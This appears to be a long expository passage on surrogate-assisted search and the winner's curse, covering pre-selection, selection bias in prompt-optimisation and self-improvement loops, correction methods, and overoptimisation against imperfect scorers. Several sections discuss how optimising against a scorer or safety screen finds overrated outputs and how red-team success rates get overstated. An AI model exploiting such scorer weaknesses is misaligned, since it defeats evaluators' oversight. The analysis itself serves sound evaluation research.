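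In *A Surrogate Model Assisted (1+1)-ES with Increased Exploitation of the Model*, Yang and Arnold (2019) show mathematically how much a search can gain from a surrogate that is often wrong. They study the simplest evolutionary search, the *(1+1) evolution strategy*, which keeps one parent and creates one offspring at a time. They build on an algorithm by Kayhani and Arnold that creates an offspring by taking a random step from the parent, then uses the surrogate to predict the offspring's value. If the prediction is no better than the parent's true value, the algorithm discards the offspring and makes its next step smaller. Otherwise it runs the full evaluation. The offspring replaces the parent only if its true value is better, and the algorithm then makes its next step larger.

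The analysis treats the surrogate's error as independent Gaussian noise, which means that each candidate gets a fresh error from a normal distribution with mean zero. Kayhani (2018), in *Design of a Surrogate Assisted (1 + 1)-ES*, likewise simulated the surrogate as a noisy version of the true function. Let δ be the offspring's true improvement over its parent and ε the error in the predicted improvement. Two probabilities then describe the screen:

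- The *evaluation probability*, P(δ + ε > 0), is the chance that an offspring gets a costly evaluation.
- The *false positive rate*, P(δ < 0 | δ + ε > 0), is the chance that an offspring with a costly evaluation turns out worse than its parent.

Here, "false positive rate" means the share of passing candidates that are bad, which is one minus the screen's precision. Statisticians often use the term for the share of bad candidates that pass.

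On the sphere function with a large number of variables, the improvement is δ = sz − s²/2, where s is the step size, scaled to the distance from the optimum and the number of variables, and z is a standard normal variable. The term s²/2 makes large steps risky, because they usually overshoot. If ϑ is the standard deviation of the surrogate's error divided by s, the evaluation probability in Kayhani and Arnold's algorithm works out to

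Φ(−s / (2√(1 + ϑ²))),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The following table applies Yang and Arnold's formulas to 1,000 offspring with a step size of 2. The gain is the average improvement per costly evaluation, on the same scale as δ.

| Surrogate error (ϑ) | Costly evaluations | Share that find no improvement | Share of improvements discarded | Gain per costly evaluation |
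|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 159 | 0% | 0% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 240 | 55% | 32% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 404 | 78% | 45% | 0.24 |
| No surrogate | 1,000 | 84% | 0% | 0.17 |

In the second row, more than half of the costly evaluations find nothing, and the surrogate rejects nearly a third of the real improvements. The search still gains more than three times as much per costly evaluation as it would without a surrogate. A search without a surrogate does better with smaller steps, but even at the best step size its gain is only 0.202. The surrogate helps because it lets the search take large steps. Most of these steps are bad, but the surrogate rejects many of the bad ones before they reach a costly evaluation.

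Yang and Arnold then use the surrogate more heavily. They draw 10, 20 or 40 trial steps, predict the result of each with the surrogate, and average roughly the best quarter into a single step. The resulting offspring goes through the same test as before, so each round still uses at most one costly evaluation. This search gains mainly from taking better steps rather than from not evaluating bad ones, and in the analysis it has a much lower false positive rate.

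They tested these algorithms on three families of functions with 2 to 16 variables, using real surrogates instead of artificial noise, and ran each algorithm 101 times on each problem. The *speed-up* is the median number of costly evaluations that the plain search needs, divided by the median number needed with a surrogate. A speed-up of 3 means that the search with a surrogate needs a third as many costly evaluations. The speed-up does not count the surrogate's running time.

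Every speed-up was above 1. Kayhani and Arnold had reported speed-ups of 1.6 to 3.5 for their algorithm. In Yang and Arnold's tests on sphere functions with 16 variables, excluding the variants that their surrogates fitted poorly, the speed-up was 1.8 to 3.4 with a single trial step and 2.9 to 4.4 with 40 trial steps. On one elongated function, the speed-up reached nearly 40. But the single-step version did better on some of the poorly fitted variants, so relying more on the surrogate can reduce the speed-up when it fits the problem poorly.

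Yang and Arnold warn that assuming independent errors is unrealistic for a deterministic surrogate, and they expect their error model to get worse as the number of trial steps grows. Averaging the ten most promising of 40 steps would cancel much of the error if the errors were independent, but a real surrogate makes similar errors on similar designs. If it has a false minimum nearby, all ten steps, and therefore their average, may lead there.

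The warning is about how the surrogate's errors on different candidates relate to each other. The proof that a separate costly evaluation removes the curse holds however those errors are related, so a false minimum can waste many costly evaluations without making their results wrong.

### An experiment with controlled accuracy

Researchers cannot easily change a real surrogate's accuracy while keeping everything else the same. Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, solved this with an artificial surrogate. Whenever the search compares two candidates, the program calculates both true values, works out which is better, and reverses the answer with a fixed probability. At an accuracy of 0.8, it reverses one answer in five. At 0.5 the answer is random, and at 1.0 it is always right. Calculating the true values for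 these comparisons does not count towards the budget.

They compared three strategies, each with a population of 40:

| Strategy | What gets a costly evaluation | What can become a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selection | Every offspring predicted to beat its parent | An offspring whose true value beats its parent's |
| Individual-based | The 20 candidates that rank highest | The 40 highest-ranked candidates, tested or not |
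| Generation-based | The best-predicted candidate after 30 generations | During those 30 generations, candidates that rank highest on the surrogate's comparisons |

In *Preselection via Classification*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) also treat pre-selection as sorting candidates into promising and unpromising ones, and argue that a label is enough to make the decision, without a numerical prediction. Their classifier gives each new candidate the majority label of the three most similar candidates in its training data. Because it outputs only a label, there is no predicted value that anyone could mistake for a result. Such a screen closely resembles a classifier that flags a language model's outputs for human review.

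Hanawa and colleagues tested surrogates with accuracies of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 on six functions from a 2015 optimisation competition. Two of the functions have a single optimum, two have many local optima, and two combine both kinds of function. They tested each function with 10 and with 30 variables. Each run could evaluate the function itself up to 2,000 times, and they averaged the results of 21 runs. They also ran the searches without a surrogate for comparison.

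On all six functions, pre-selection improved steadily as the surrogate became more accurate. At an accuracy of 0.5, it performed about as well as the search without a surrogate. The individual-based strategy stopped improving significantly at an accuracy of about 0.7, and the generation-based strategy at about 0.8.

Wrong predictions have different effects in the three strategies. In pre-selection, a false positive is an offspring that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be better than its parent. The algorithm uses one full evaluation on it, then rejects it because it is worse. A false negative does more lasting damage, because the algorithm discards a better offspring without evaluating it. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that these lost offspring explain why pre-selection did worse than the individual-based strategy when surrogate accuracy was low.

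Suppose that 100 of 1,000 offspring are better than their parents. A surrogate with an accuracy of 0.8 passes 80 of these and 180 of the other 900, so the search finds 80 improvements in 260 costly evaluations, or about 31 per hundred. A surrogate with an accuracy of 0.5 passes 50 and 450, so the search finds 10 per hundred. This is the same rate as without a surrogate, which explains why a coin toss neither helped nor hurt. The search loses none of its evaluation budget when the surrogate discards an improvement, because creating more offspring doesn't use any.

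In the other two strategies, a false positive can survive without a costly evaluation. The individual-based strategy compares two candidates by their true values if both have had the costly evaluation, but otherwise relies on the surrogate, so a wrong prediction can make an untested candidate a parent. The generation-based strategy produces 30 generations of 40 offspring before any candidate gets a costly evaluation, so wrong predictions can influence 1,200 offspring in a row. With an accuracy of 0.5 and 30 variables, this strategy finished with worse results than the search without a surrogate on five of the six functions.

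These errors sometimes seemed to help. With 30 variables, the generation-based strategy got its best result at an accuracy of 0.8 or 0.9, rather than 1.0, on five of the six functions. Most of the differences above 0.8 were not statistically significant, so the evidence that errors help is weak. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that errors keep some worse candidates in the population, and that this variety can help the search escape local optima. Pre-selection gets no such benefit because the costly evaluation removes the worse candidates.

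To find the accuracy at which one strategy overtakes another, they ran further tests in steps of 0.01. They recommend the individual-based strategy for accuracies up to 0.56, the generation-based strategy from 0.57 to 0.99, and pre-selection only for a perfect surrogate. The results don't always match these recommendations. With a perfect surrogate, pre-selection was better on three functions with 30 variables, but on the other three the generation-based strategy was better or no different. On one of the composite functions, pre-selection also did best at most accuracies above 0.9.

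The artificial surrogate probably favours the generation-based strategy. It reverses comparisons at random, so a bad candidate that wins one comparison will probably lose the next, and many of the errors cancel out over 30 generations. A real surrogate would overrate the same bad candidate every time, so it can have a false optimum, which the artificial one cannot. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that they kept accuracy constant and uniform, while a real surrogate's accuracy varies between regions and tends to improve as the search collects more data. Their thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a real surrogate must be before a search can safely run on it for 30 generations.

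### Search speed and reported values

Nearly all of these experiments measure how good a solution the search finds with a given number of costly evaluations, or how many it needs to reach a given solution. A recent theoretical paper, Kramer's *Linear Evaluation Complexity of Surrogate-Assisted (1 + 1)-EA on OneMax* (2026), uses the same measure. It studies a search that starts from a random string of n zeros and ones and tries to reach a string of all ones. Kramer proves that the number of costly evaluations can grow in proportion to n, instead of n log n, if the surrogate has a fixed accuracy and the search runs a costly evaluation only about once every log n rounds. In simulations with an accuracy of 0.9 and 1,600 digits, the average number fell from 28,831 to 4,971, a factor of 5.8, although the paper's text describes the savings as more than tenfold.

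A surrogate can speed up a search even if its predictions are biased. If every prediction is ten units too low, a pre-selection algorithm that ranks its offspring chooses the same survivors and is just as fast. Some algorithms use optimistic scores on purpose. Nishihara and colleagues combine several surrogates and treat the disagreement between them as uncertainty. Their screen imitates a *lower confidence bound*, which for a quantity like drag is the predicted value minus an allowance for uncertainty. Uncertain candidates get better scores than their predictions alone would give them, so the search also tests designs about which little is known. Such a score is useful for choosing what to simulate, but it is deliberately optimistic as an estimate of drag.

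*Energy and Quality of Surrogate-Assisted Search Algorithms* (2025) compares the surrogate predictions used in its searches with true values calculated separately afterwards. When the surrogates were trained only before the search, their predictions differed substantially from the true values. Retraining during the search reduced the average error to 6.8% in one version and 2.8% in another. Even then, the predictions explained almost none of the variation between candidates, with R² values of 0.11 and −0.07 (1 would be perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). The searches still succeeded, so a fast search or a small average error is not good evidence that a surrogate can tell good candidates from bad ones.

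The research shows that in pre-selection, a surrogate's errors determine which candidates get a costly evaluation and how many of those evaluations find nothing, but the survivors' recorded values come from the costly evaluation alone. Strategies that keep untested candidates can rank predictions alongside true values. The best value in the population may then be a prediction that the algorithm selected because it looked good, which is the winner's curse again.

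But these experiments do not independently test whether survivors' costly scores are biased, because the costly evaluation has no error on most of the benchmark functions. Repeating it would give the same score, so selection cannot inflate it. Real simulations can have numerical errors, and human reviewers disagree with each other.

The benchmarks also count a discarded candidate as a loss only if it slows the search. An engineer who misses one good wing design can usually find another that is nearly as good, but a safety evaluator with a fixed set of outputs cannot make up for missing a dangerous one by finding another. A measure of search speed would not show that it was missed.

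## What happens when only the best survivor is reported?

Reporting only the best survivor brings back the winner's curse, even when the screen introduced no bias, because the evaluator chooses that candidate for its high score on the costly evaluation. Human reviews and red-teaming trials have random error, so the top-scoring candidate is usually both good and lucky, and its score tends to overstate how good it is.

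Suppose a red team tries 50 attacks 20 times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 30%. The mean observed rate across all 50 will be close to 30%, but the highest observed rate will average about 54%. With 200 trials per attack, the highest will still average about 37%.

### One winner from 1,000 candidates

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the error. If the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high on average by

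(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The last factor, κ, is the expected maximum of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each candidate. It is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. On average, the winner scores σκ above the mean, and a fraction 1 − h² of that lead comes from luck.

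The earlier example with normal distributions can show how screening affects this error. There are 1,000 candidates whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. The screen has an error of 1, and the costly evaluation has an error of 0.5. The evaluator can test all the candidates, the 50 that the screen ranks highest, or 50 chosen at random.

| Plan | Best costly score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
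|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| Screen, then test 50 | 3.49 | 2.87 | 0.62 |
| Test 50 at random | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.50 |

The middle row is based on a normal distribution for the survivors' true values. This isn't exact, because the screen has removed the low scores, but it is close, because half of the variance in the true values comes from a component that is independent of the screen's score. Selection leaves that component normal.

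When the evaluator tests all 1,000, the costly scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and noise makes up 20% of that. The overstatement is 0.2 × 1.118 × 3.24 = 0.72. Testing a random 50 leaves the share of noise the same but gives fewer chances for an extreme error, so the overstatement falls to 0.2 × 1.118 × 2.25 = 0.50.

The screen also cuts the number of contenders to 50, but their true values are similar, with a standard deviation of only 0.75, while the error of the costly evaluation is still 0.5. Noise now makes up 30.5% of the variance and affects the ranking more, so the overstatement is 0.305 × 0.905 × 2.25 = 0.62. This is less than for testing everything, because there are fewer contenders, and more than for a random 50, because the contenders are closer together.

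The screen is still useful, because with 50 costly evaluations it finds a candidate almost as good as the one that 1,000 would find. A stricter screen that passes only 10 candidates would find a winner whose true value is 2.83, overstated by 0.43. The quality of the costly evaluation matters more than the strictness of the screen. If the evaluation's error doubles to 1, the overstatement for 50 survivors nearly triples, to 1.80.

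In AI work, the score from a costly evaluation is often an average over test questions, so more questions mean less noise. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that when several models take the same test, the first fraction α of the questions generates a fraction √α of the total bias, so the first quarter produces half of it. The number of extra correct answers the winner gets by luck grows with the square root of the number of questions. That number shrinks as a share of all the questions, so a test four times as long halves the bias in the average score.

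### Measurements in AI development

Hu and Tang measured the effect in self-improvement loops, in which an AI system rewrites part of itself and keeps the new version if it scores better. Their main experiments used small models from the Qwen family. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four new instructions. The loop tested these on the same small set of questions every round and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The loop has no separate screening step, so any inflation comes from choosing on the test scores themselves. Hu and Tang measured this inflation by scoring instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used.

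The main study, registered in advance, covered three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). When the loop used 16 questions to choose, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The theory predicted the average error well in the first round, before the loop had reused any questions. With 16 questions, the first accepted rewrites overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, against a prediction of 9.0. With 64 questions, the average overstatement was 3.2 points, against a prediction of 3.8. The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the overstatement was 12.9 points, against a prediction of 7.0.

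Unlike the simple formula, these predictions account for the loop's rule of accepting only apparent improvements. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of rewrites truly improved on the current instruction. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by one standard error of the comparison, the loop accepts it only when chance error hides the loss, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the measured gain is 1.53 standard errors too high on average, so the harmful rewrite appears to improve accuracy by about half a standard error.

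Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that evolves instructions for a language model and returns the one with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions, the gains were:

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on the unused questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so this inflation affects the scores a user sees during a run but not those published gains.

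Choosing among a fixed list of prompts has the same effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures this bias in two small models, using up to 100 prompts and 20 to 200 test questions. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of questions. It reached 8.8 percentage points with 100 prompts and 100 questions on Subj, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

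Prompts for the same task tend to produce correct answers to the same questions, so their chance errors are correlated. By the paper's two estimates, a pool of 105 to 111 prompts behaves like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. A correction that assumes 100 independent prompts subtracts too much, and in these tests it was worse than no correction. But the largest measured bias, 8.8 points, is hard to reconcile with so few independent prompts. With 100 questions, the standard error of a prompt's accuracy is at most 5 points, so the luckiest of four independent prompts would exceed its true accuracy by only about 5 points. The estimates are therefore better evidence that correlation matters than of how much to subtract.

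The evidence from larger benchmarks is weaker than it first looks. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They propose a reporting method, SIREN, which fixes the shortlist of tuned prompts and repeatedly splits a set of questions not used in tuning into two halves. Scores on one half determine each prompt's weight, the other half is used to measure the weighted average score, and SIREN averages the results over the splits.

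The best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points. In one of the four comparisons, SIREN matched the reference in 42 of 44 cases on whether tuning had helped, while the best prompt's score matched it in only 21.

Most of this difference comes from the choice of reference, which uses SIREN's own weighting. The weights are proportional to the exponential of the accuracy, so a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and a prompt that is truly better than average exceeds it even without luck. When Zhang and his co-authors compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were nearly equal, at 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN.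 The winner's curse was small on these benchmarks, and much of the difference came from whether a method reports the best prompt or a weighted mixture.

Even when the bias in the score is small, it can be unclear which candidate is best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* examines rankings of language models, using data calibrated to a public leaderboard. When the prompts were resampled, the top-ranked model was truly the best 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper proposes publishing a set of plausible winners, designed to contain the best model at least 95% of the time.

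### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to evaluate the winner again and report only the new result. In the example with 50 survivors, four new evaluations of the winner would average 2.87, its true value, with a standard error of 0.25. They would add 8% to spending on the costly stage. The evaluator has to exclude the original 3.49 from the average and publish the new figure even if it is disappointing. If the evaluator instead moves on to the runner-up after a poor retest, and publishes whichever candidate finally does well, that adds a third round of selection.

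In *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs Through Bayesian Optimization*, Richter, Friede and Rahnenführer (2021) re-tested the winner of a surrogate-guided search. They were looking for clinical trial designs with high statistical power, and estimated each design's power from 1,000 simulated trials. The search used 116 evaluations. From the designs already tested, they chose the one with the best surrogate prediction, because the surrogate smooths out some of the noise in single results. They then evaluated that design 20 more times and judged the search only by these new results. The search found designs about as good as those from an exhaustive search of 1,350, in roughly a sixteenth of the time.

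A retest can remove the bias and still leave a large random error. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 unused questions, which required a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But 5.7 points is as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

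An evaluator who cannot collect new data can split the existing data. *Sample splitting* uses one half to choose the winner and the other half to estimate its value. *Cross-fitting* repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates, which uses the data more efficiently. The two halves may choose different winners, in which case the average does not estimate the value of either one.

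*Shrinkage* pulls the winner's score towards the mean, as in Smith and Winkler's adjustment. After screening, it should pull towards the mean of the survivors. In the example, this gives the correct value, 1.46 + 0.695 × (3.49 − 1.46) = 2.87. Shrinking towards the whole pool's mean of 0, with the pool's multiplier of 0.8, would give 2.79, which is slightly too low. Shrinkage requires no extra evaluations. Over 151 runs with 16 questions, it largely removed the average overstatement in Hu and Tang's loops, but the bias in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

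*Conditional inference* estimates the winner's true value from its score, given that it won. The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey worked out a version for this problem. The winner's score must lie above the runner-up's, so if the errors are normal and independent, it follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. Their estimate is the true value that would make the observed score the median of this distribution.

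Suppose the winner scores 3.0 and the error is 0.5. If the runner-up scored 2.0, the estimate is 2.98, almost unchanged. If the runner-up scored 2.9, the estimate falls to 1.35, because a winning margin of only 0.1 would be unusual for a candidate with a true value near 3. The confidence intervals can also become extremely wide when the top two scores are close. Andrews and his co-authors therefore also propose a *hybrid* method, which first builds an interval wide enough to cover every candidate at once and then calculates the conditional answer only within that range.

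*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) avoids conditioning. In the example, a standard 95% interval extends 0.98 either side of the score, while a simple interval that stays valid whichever of the 50 candidates wins has to extend 1.65. The paper's *zoom correction* adjusts the width to the number of close rivals. Candidates far behind the winner hardly widen the interval, and if there are no close rivals, the interval is almost as narrow as the standard one. The corrected interval also extends further below the score than above it. The method works for correlated candidates and non-normal errors, but it needs a reliable limit on how large the errors can be, and it gives a range rather than a better single estimate.

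### When a correction does harm

The best correction depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes how far the winner's score lies above the winner's own true value from how far it lies above the best candidate's true value. The difference between these two amounts is the *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best candidate.

In the screened example, the best of the 1,000 candidates has an expected true value of 3.24. The winner's score of 3.49 is 0.62 above the winner's own true value but only 0.25 above the best candidate's, so the regret, the gap between the two true values, is 0.37. Testing 50 candidates at random instead gives a top score of 2.51, which is 0.50 above that winner's true value but 0.73 below the best candidate's. If high values mean harm, the same published score can overstate the harm of the reported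 output and understate the worst case. Lowering the score to correct the first error would make the second one larger.

Sample splitting also makes the choice worse, because the experimenter chooses with only half the data. If two treatments are tested on 50 people each and their effects differ by 0.2 standard deviations, an experimenter picks the worse one 16% of the time with all the data and 24% of the time with half. Hu and Tang tried a related rule, in which the loop chose a rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the simple rule, though the difference could be due to chance.

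Berman and colleagues compared the methods in simulated experiments with different gaps between treatments. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were equal or nearly equal. When the gap was 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected score did best on almost every measure. Luck rarely determines the winner when the gap is that large, so a correction mostly adds random error. The uncorrected ranking was best for choosing a treatment, as opposed to estimating its value, at every gap where the choice mattered.

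Extra random error matters when a decision depends on clearing a threshold. A company that tests a new version of its website against a well-tuned old one may find a real improvement, correct the estimate, and end up with an interval too wide to justify the change. How serious this is depends on the size of the gaps between treatments. In simulations that Berman and his co-authors matched to a commercial testing platform, 82% of the treatments had no effect and the best two differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on average. Cross-fitting and shrinkage reduced the bias in these simulations, but using the uncorrected ranking still led to the best choices.

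### Searching with noisy scores

Antipov and Doerr (2025) prove in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* that when a search compares candidates over many rounds, it can be a mistake to re-evaluate the current best each time to keep one lucky score from doing lasting damage. They study a search with one parent and one offspring on a standard test problem, LeadingOnes. A candidate is a string of n zeros and ones, and its score is the number of ones before the first zero. Noise sometimes flips a digit before the program calculates the score.

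If the search re-evaluates the parent in every round, it stays efficient only when the probability of noise is at most about log n/n², where n is the length of the string. For a string of 100 digits, that is on the order of one evaluation in 2,000. If the search keeps the parent's first score instead, it can tolerate noise in a fixed share of evaluations, however long the string. For example, when a common kind of noise flips a single digit in half of all evaluations, the search provably needs at most about 60,000 rounds on average for a string of 100 digits.

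Re-evaluation hurts because it gives noise a new chance in every round to make a good parent look bad, and a worse offspring can then replace it. A single lucky score does limited damage because the search can recover from it. For example, the string 11011110 has a true score of 2, but if noise flips the third digit during the evaluation, the search records a score of 7. An offspring can then replace this parent only by scoring at least 7. A mutation that flips the same digit produces such an offspring, with a true score of 7.

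Hu and Tang suspect a similar effect, which they call *lock-in*, in self-improvement loops. The current instruction's inflated score makes it harder for the next rewrite to be accepted, which may keep out some useful changes as well as harmful ones. Drawing new questions every round did not improve final accuracy in the one setting where they tried it.

Keeping the old score can therefore help a search, but the score still isn't fit to publish. If the search stopped before finding that offspring, it would return 11011110 with a score of 7, while a new evaluation without noise would give 2. Any single evaluation may be noisy, so the evaluator should re-evaluate the final candidate several times and publish the average of only the new results.

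## What happens when candidates are optimised against the screen?

A search that optimises candidates to score well on the screen tends to find those whose screen scores are most inflated. The screen can then be far less accurate on the candidates that pass it than on ordinary candidates. If every candidate that passes gets a costly evaluation, the costly scores are still right on average, under the conditions described earlier. But some costly tests return no score, and some evaluators skip the costly stage and publish the screening result instead.

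### From filtering to search

When a screen filters a fixed pool of candidates, its errors affect only which ones are selected. In a safety review, for example, the transcripts exist before a model judge scores them. A search uses the screen's scores to decide which candidates to create next, so the screen's errors also affect which candidates exist.

Suppose one in 100,000 possible designs has a flaw that the surrogate cannot detect, so the surrogate predicts an excellent value when the true value is poor. A pool of 1,000 random designs has only a 1% chance of containing one of these, so a test of the surrogate on 1,000 random designs will almost certainly miss the problem. But a search that keeps altering designs to improve the prediction may fill its whole shortlist with flawed ones.

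*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) draws the same distinction between testing a surrogate on random designs and optimising against it. An optimiser tends to select designs that are rare or absent in the training data and have favourable prediction errors. The paper's optimiser therefore rejects any wing that is too far from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. This rule could exclude the best designs, which may also lie where data are scarce, as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out.

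*HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing tiny inductors for computer chips, reports that a search can end at a false optimum even when the surrogate was accurate on designs held out from its training.

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N outputs from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. It falls between filtering and search. The scores do not change how the model writes, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a larger N makes it easier to find an output that the scorer overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, the true quality of the chosen output commonly rose with N at first and then fell.

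Stricter selection can lower the survivors' true values when the largest errors belong to particular kinds of candidates, whereas it always raised them in the earlier example with normal distributions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with exact calculations in a small model. When the scorer overrated rare, poor outputs, optimising against it first raised the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. When the scorer's largest error was on an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start, even under best-of-N selection. Filtering is therefore safer than searching only if the badly overrated candidates are rare in the pool.

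### An accurate model with a worthless optimum

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that a model can be highly accurate on ordinary data and still be completely wrong about the option it ranks highest. They study research that uses a model trained on past outcomes to choose better decisions. Of the 55 such papers they found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 estimated the benefit of those decisions from a model's predictions.

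In the paper's main example, the decision is a dose between 0 and 1. With numbers filled in, the true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at a dose of 0 to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. The researchers have unlimited, noise-free data at randomly chosen doses, but they fit a straight line through zero. The best fit has a slope of 99.5, is within 1.5 points of the truth for every dose up to 0.99, and explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. Its highest prediction is 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is 0.

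More generally, suppose the peak has height y and is at a dose of 1 − ε. The line's mean squared error is ε(4 − ε)y²/12, and the line overstates the outcome at the dose chosen using it by (2 − ε)y/2. As ε shrinks, the mean squared error approaches zero while the overstatement approaches the height of the peak.

The same example can show how filtering differs from searching. In the table below, a screen uses the fitted line to score a number of random doses and picks the one with the best prediction.

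| Doses scored | Average prediction for the chosen dose | Average true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| 100 | 98.5 | 62.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.4 | 10.0 |
| Every dose (a full search) | 99.5 | 0 |

With ten doses, the screen is very useful and its predictions are only slightly optimistic. With 1,000, it nearly always picks a dose beyond the peak. The line is equally accurate on random doses however many are screened, so testing it on random doses would not show whether the screen helps or harms.

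Sample splitting does not help here, because it removes only the bias from chance errors, and this example has no chance errors. Both halves of the data give the same fitted line, so the second model also predicts 99.5, whereas one real trial at a dose of 1 would return 0. This result is a reason not to check one model's choice with another model, and it is consistent with the proof that a separate costly evaluation removes the curse.

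Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop at 0.99 is artificial. They needed it because the example has only one variable. With many variables, far more combinations are rare in the data, which leaves more room for large errors that hardly affect average accuracy.

A model of the right form can fail in the same way if its fitting procedure shrinks uncertain effects towards zero, which is called *regularisation*. Suppose that nearly all past refugees went to city B and very few to city A. A refugee's outcome is b times a trait x in either city, and x averages zero. With so few people in A, it is hard to tell from the data whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, so the regularised model splits the effect, with half applying everywhere and half only in B. It then predicts that people with a negative x would do better in A, where the predicted effect of x is half as large.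 Its predictions remain accurate for B, which supplies almost all of the data. If x follows a standard normal distribution and each person is assigned to the city with the better predicted outcome, the model predicts an average outcome of about 0.2b, when the true average is zero.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations in the United States, imitating a 2018 study by Bansak and colleagues. A person's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the location, but not on the match between them. Because every location was also full, no assignment could change the expected employment rate. Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees nevertheless predicted gains for 1,000 new ones. The type Bansak and colleagues had used predicted a gain of around 60%. Two other types predicted smaller gains, but they made larger errors than this one under other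 settings. Checking the assignments with models retrained on resampled data did not reliably remove the false gains.

Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimated gains of this size when there are none, though it does not prove the published gains false. Bansak and colleagues have since developed estimates that use actual outcomes instead of predicted ones.

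### Wing designs that cannot be tested

*WingBench* records what happens when a search optimises against a real surrogate and then runs much slower tests. Each search looks for a wing, described by 38 variables, with a high ratio of lift to drag. It can make up to 4,096 predictions with AeroTransformer, a surrogate that takes about a second per wing. It can also run 32 computational fluid dynamics (CFD) tests, which simulate the airflow in detail and average about 30 processor-core hours each. A wing's score is the geometric mean of its lift-to-drag ratios at three speeds. The benchmark's three tasks (low, nominal and high load) differ in how much lift the wing must produce.

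These tests return a score only if the program can fill the space around the wing with a mesh of small cells and the airflow calculation then finishes successfully at all three speeds within a time limit. Of 6,629 test requests, 4,009 returned no score. AeroTransformer was trained only on simulations that had succeeded, so it predicts a score even for a wing whose test will fail, and that score can be as good as any other wing's.

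*WingBench* gives both the predicted and the tested scores for some of the searches that AI agents ran:

| Task and test | Predicted score | Tested score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low load, test 1 | 20.64 | None | |
| Low load, test 2 | 18.30 | 16.04 | 14% |
| Low load, test 3 | 19.08 | 15.74 | 21% |
| Nominal load, test 1 | 32.76 | 32.06 | 2% |
| Nominal load, test 2 | 35.70 | 33.15 | 8% |
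| High load, test 4 | 24.85 | 24.89 | None |

At both low and nominal load, the surrogate's overstatement of the score grew as the agent found wings with better predictions. Between the second and third tests at low load, the predicted score rose by 0.78 while the tested score fell by 0.30. At nominal load, the agent responded by adding a penalty for distance from the surrogate's training data, and its next two wings both scored 33.40.

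These are selected cases, so they do not show the average overstatement. The surrogate was sometimes very accurate. In another search at nominal load, its predictions stayed within 0.5% of the tested scores, while those of a model trained by the agent were about 12% too high.

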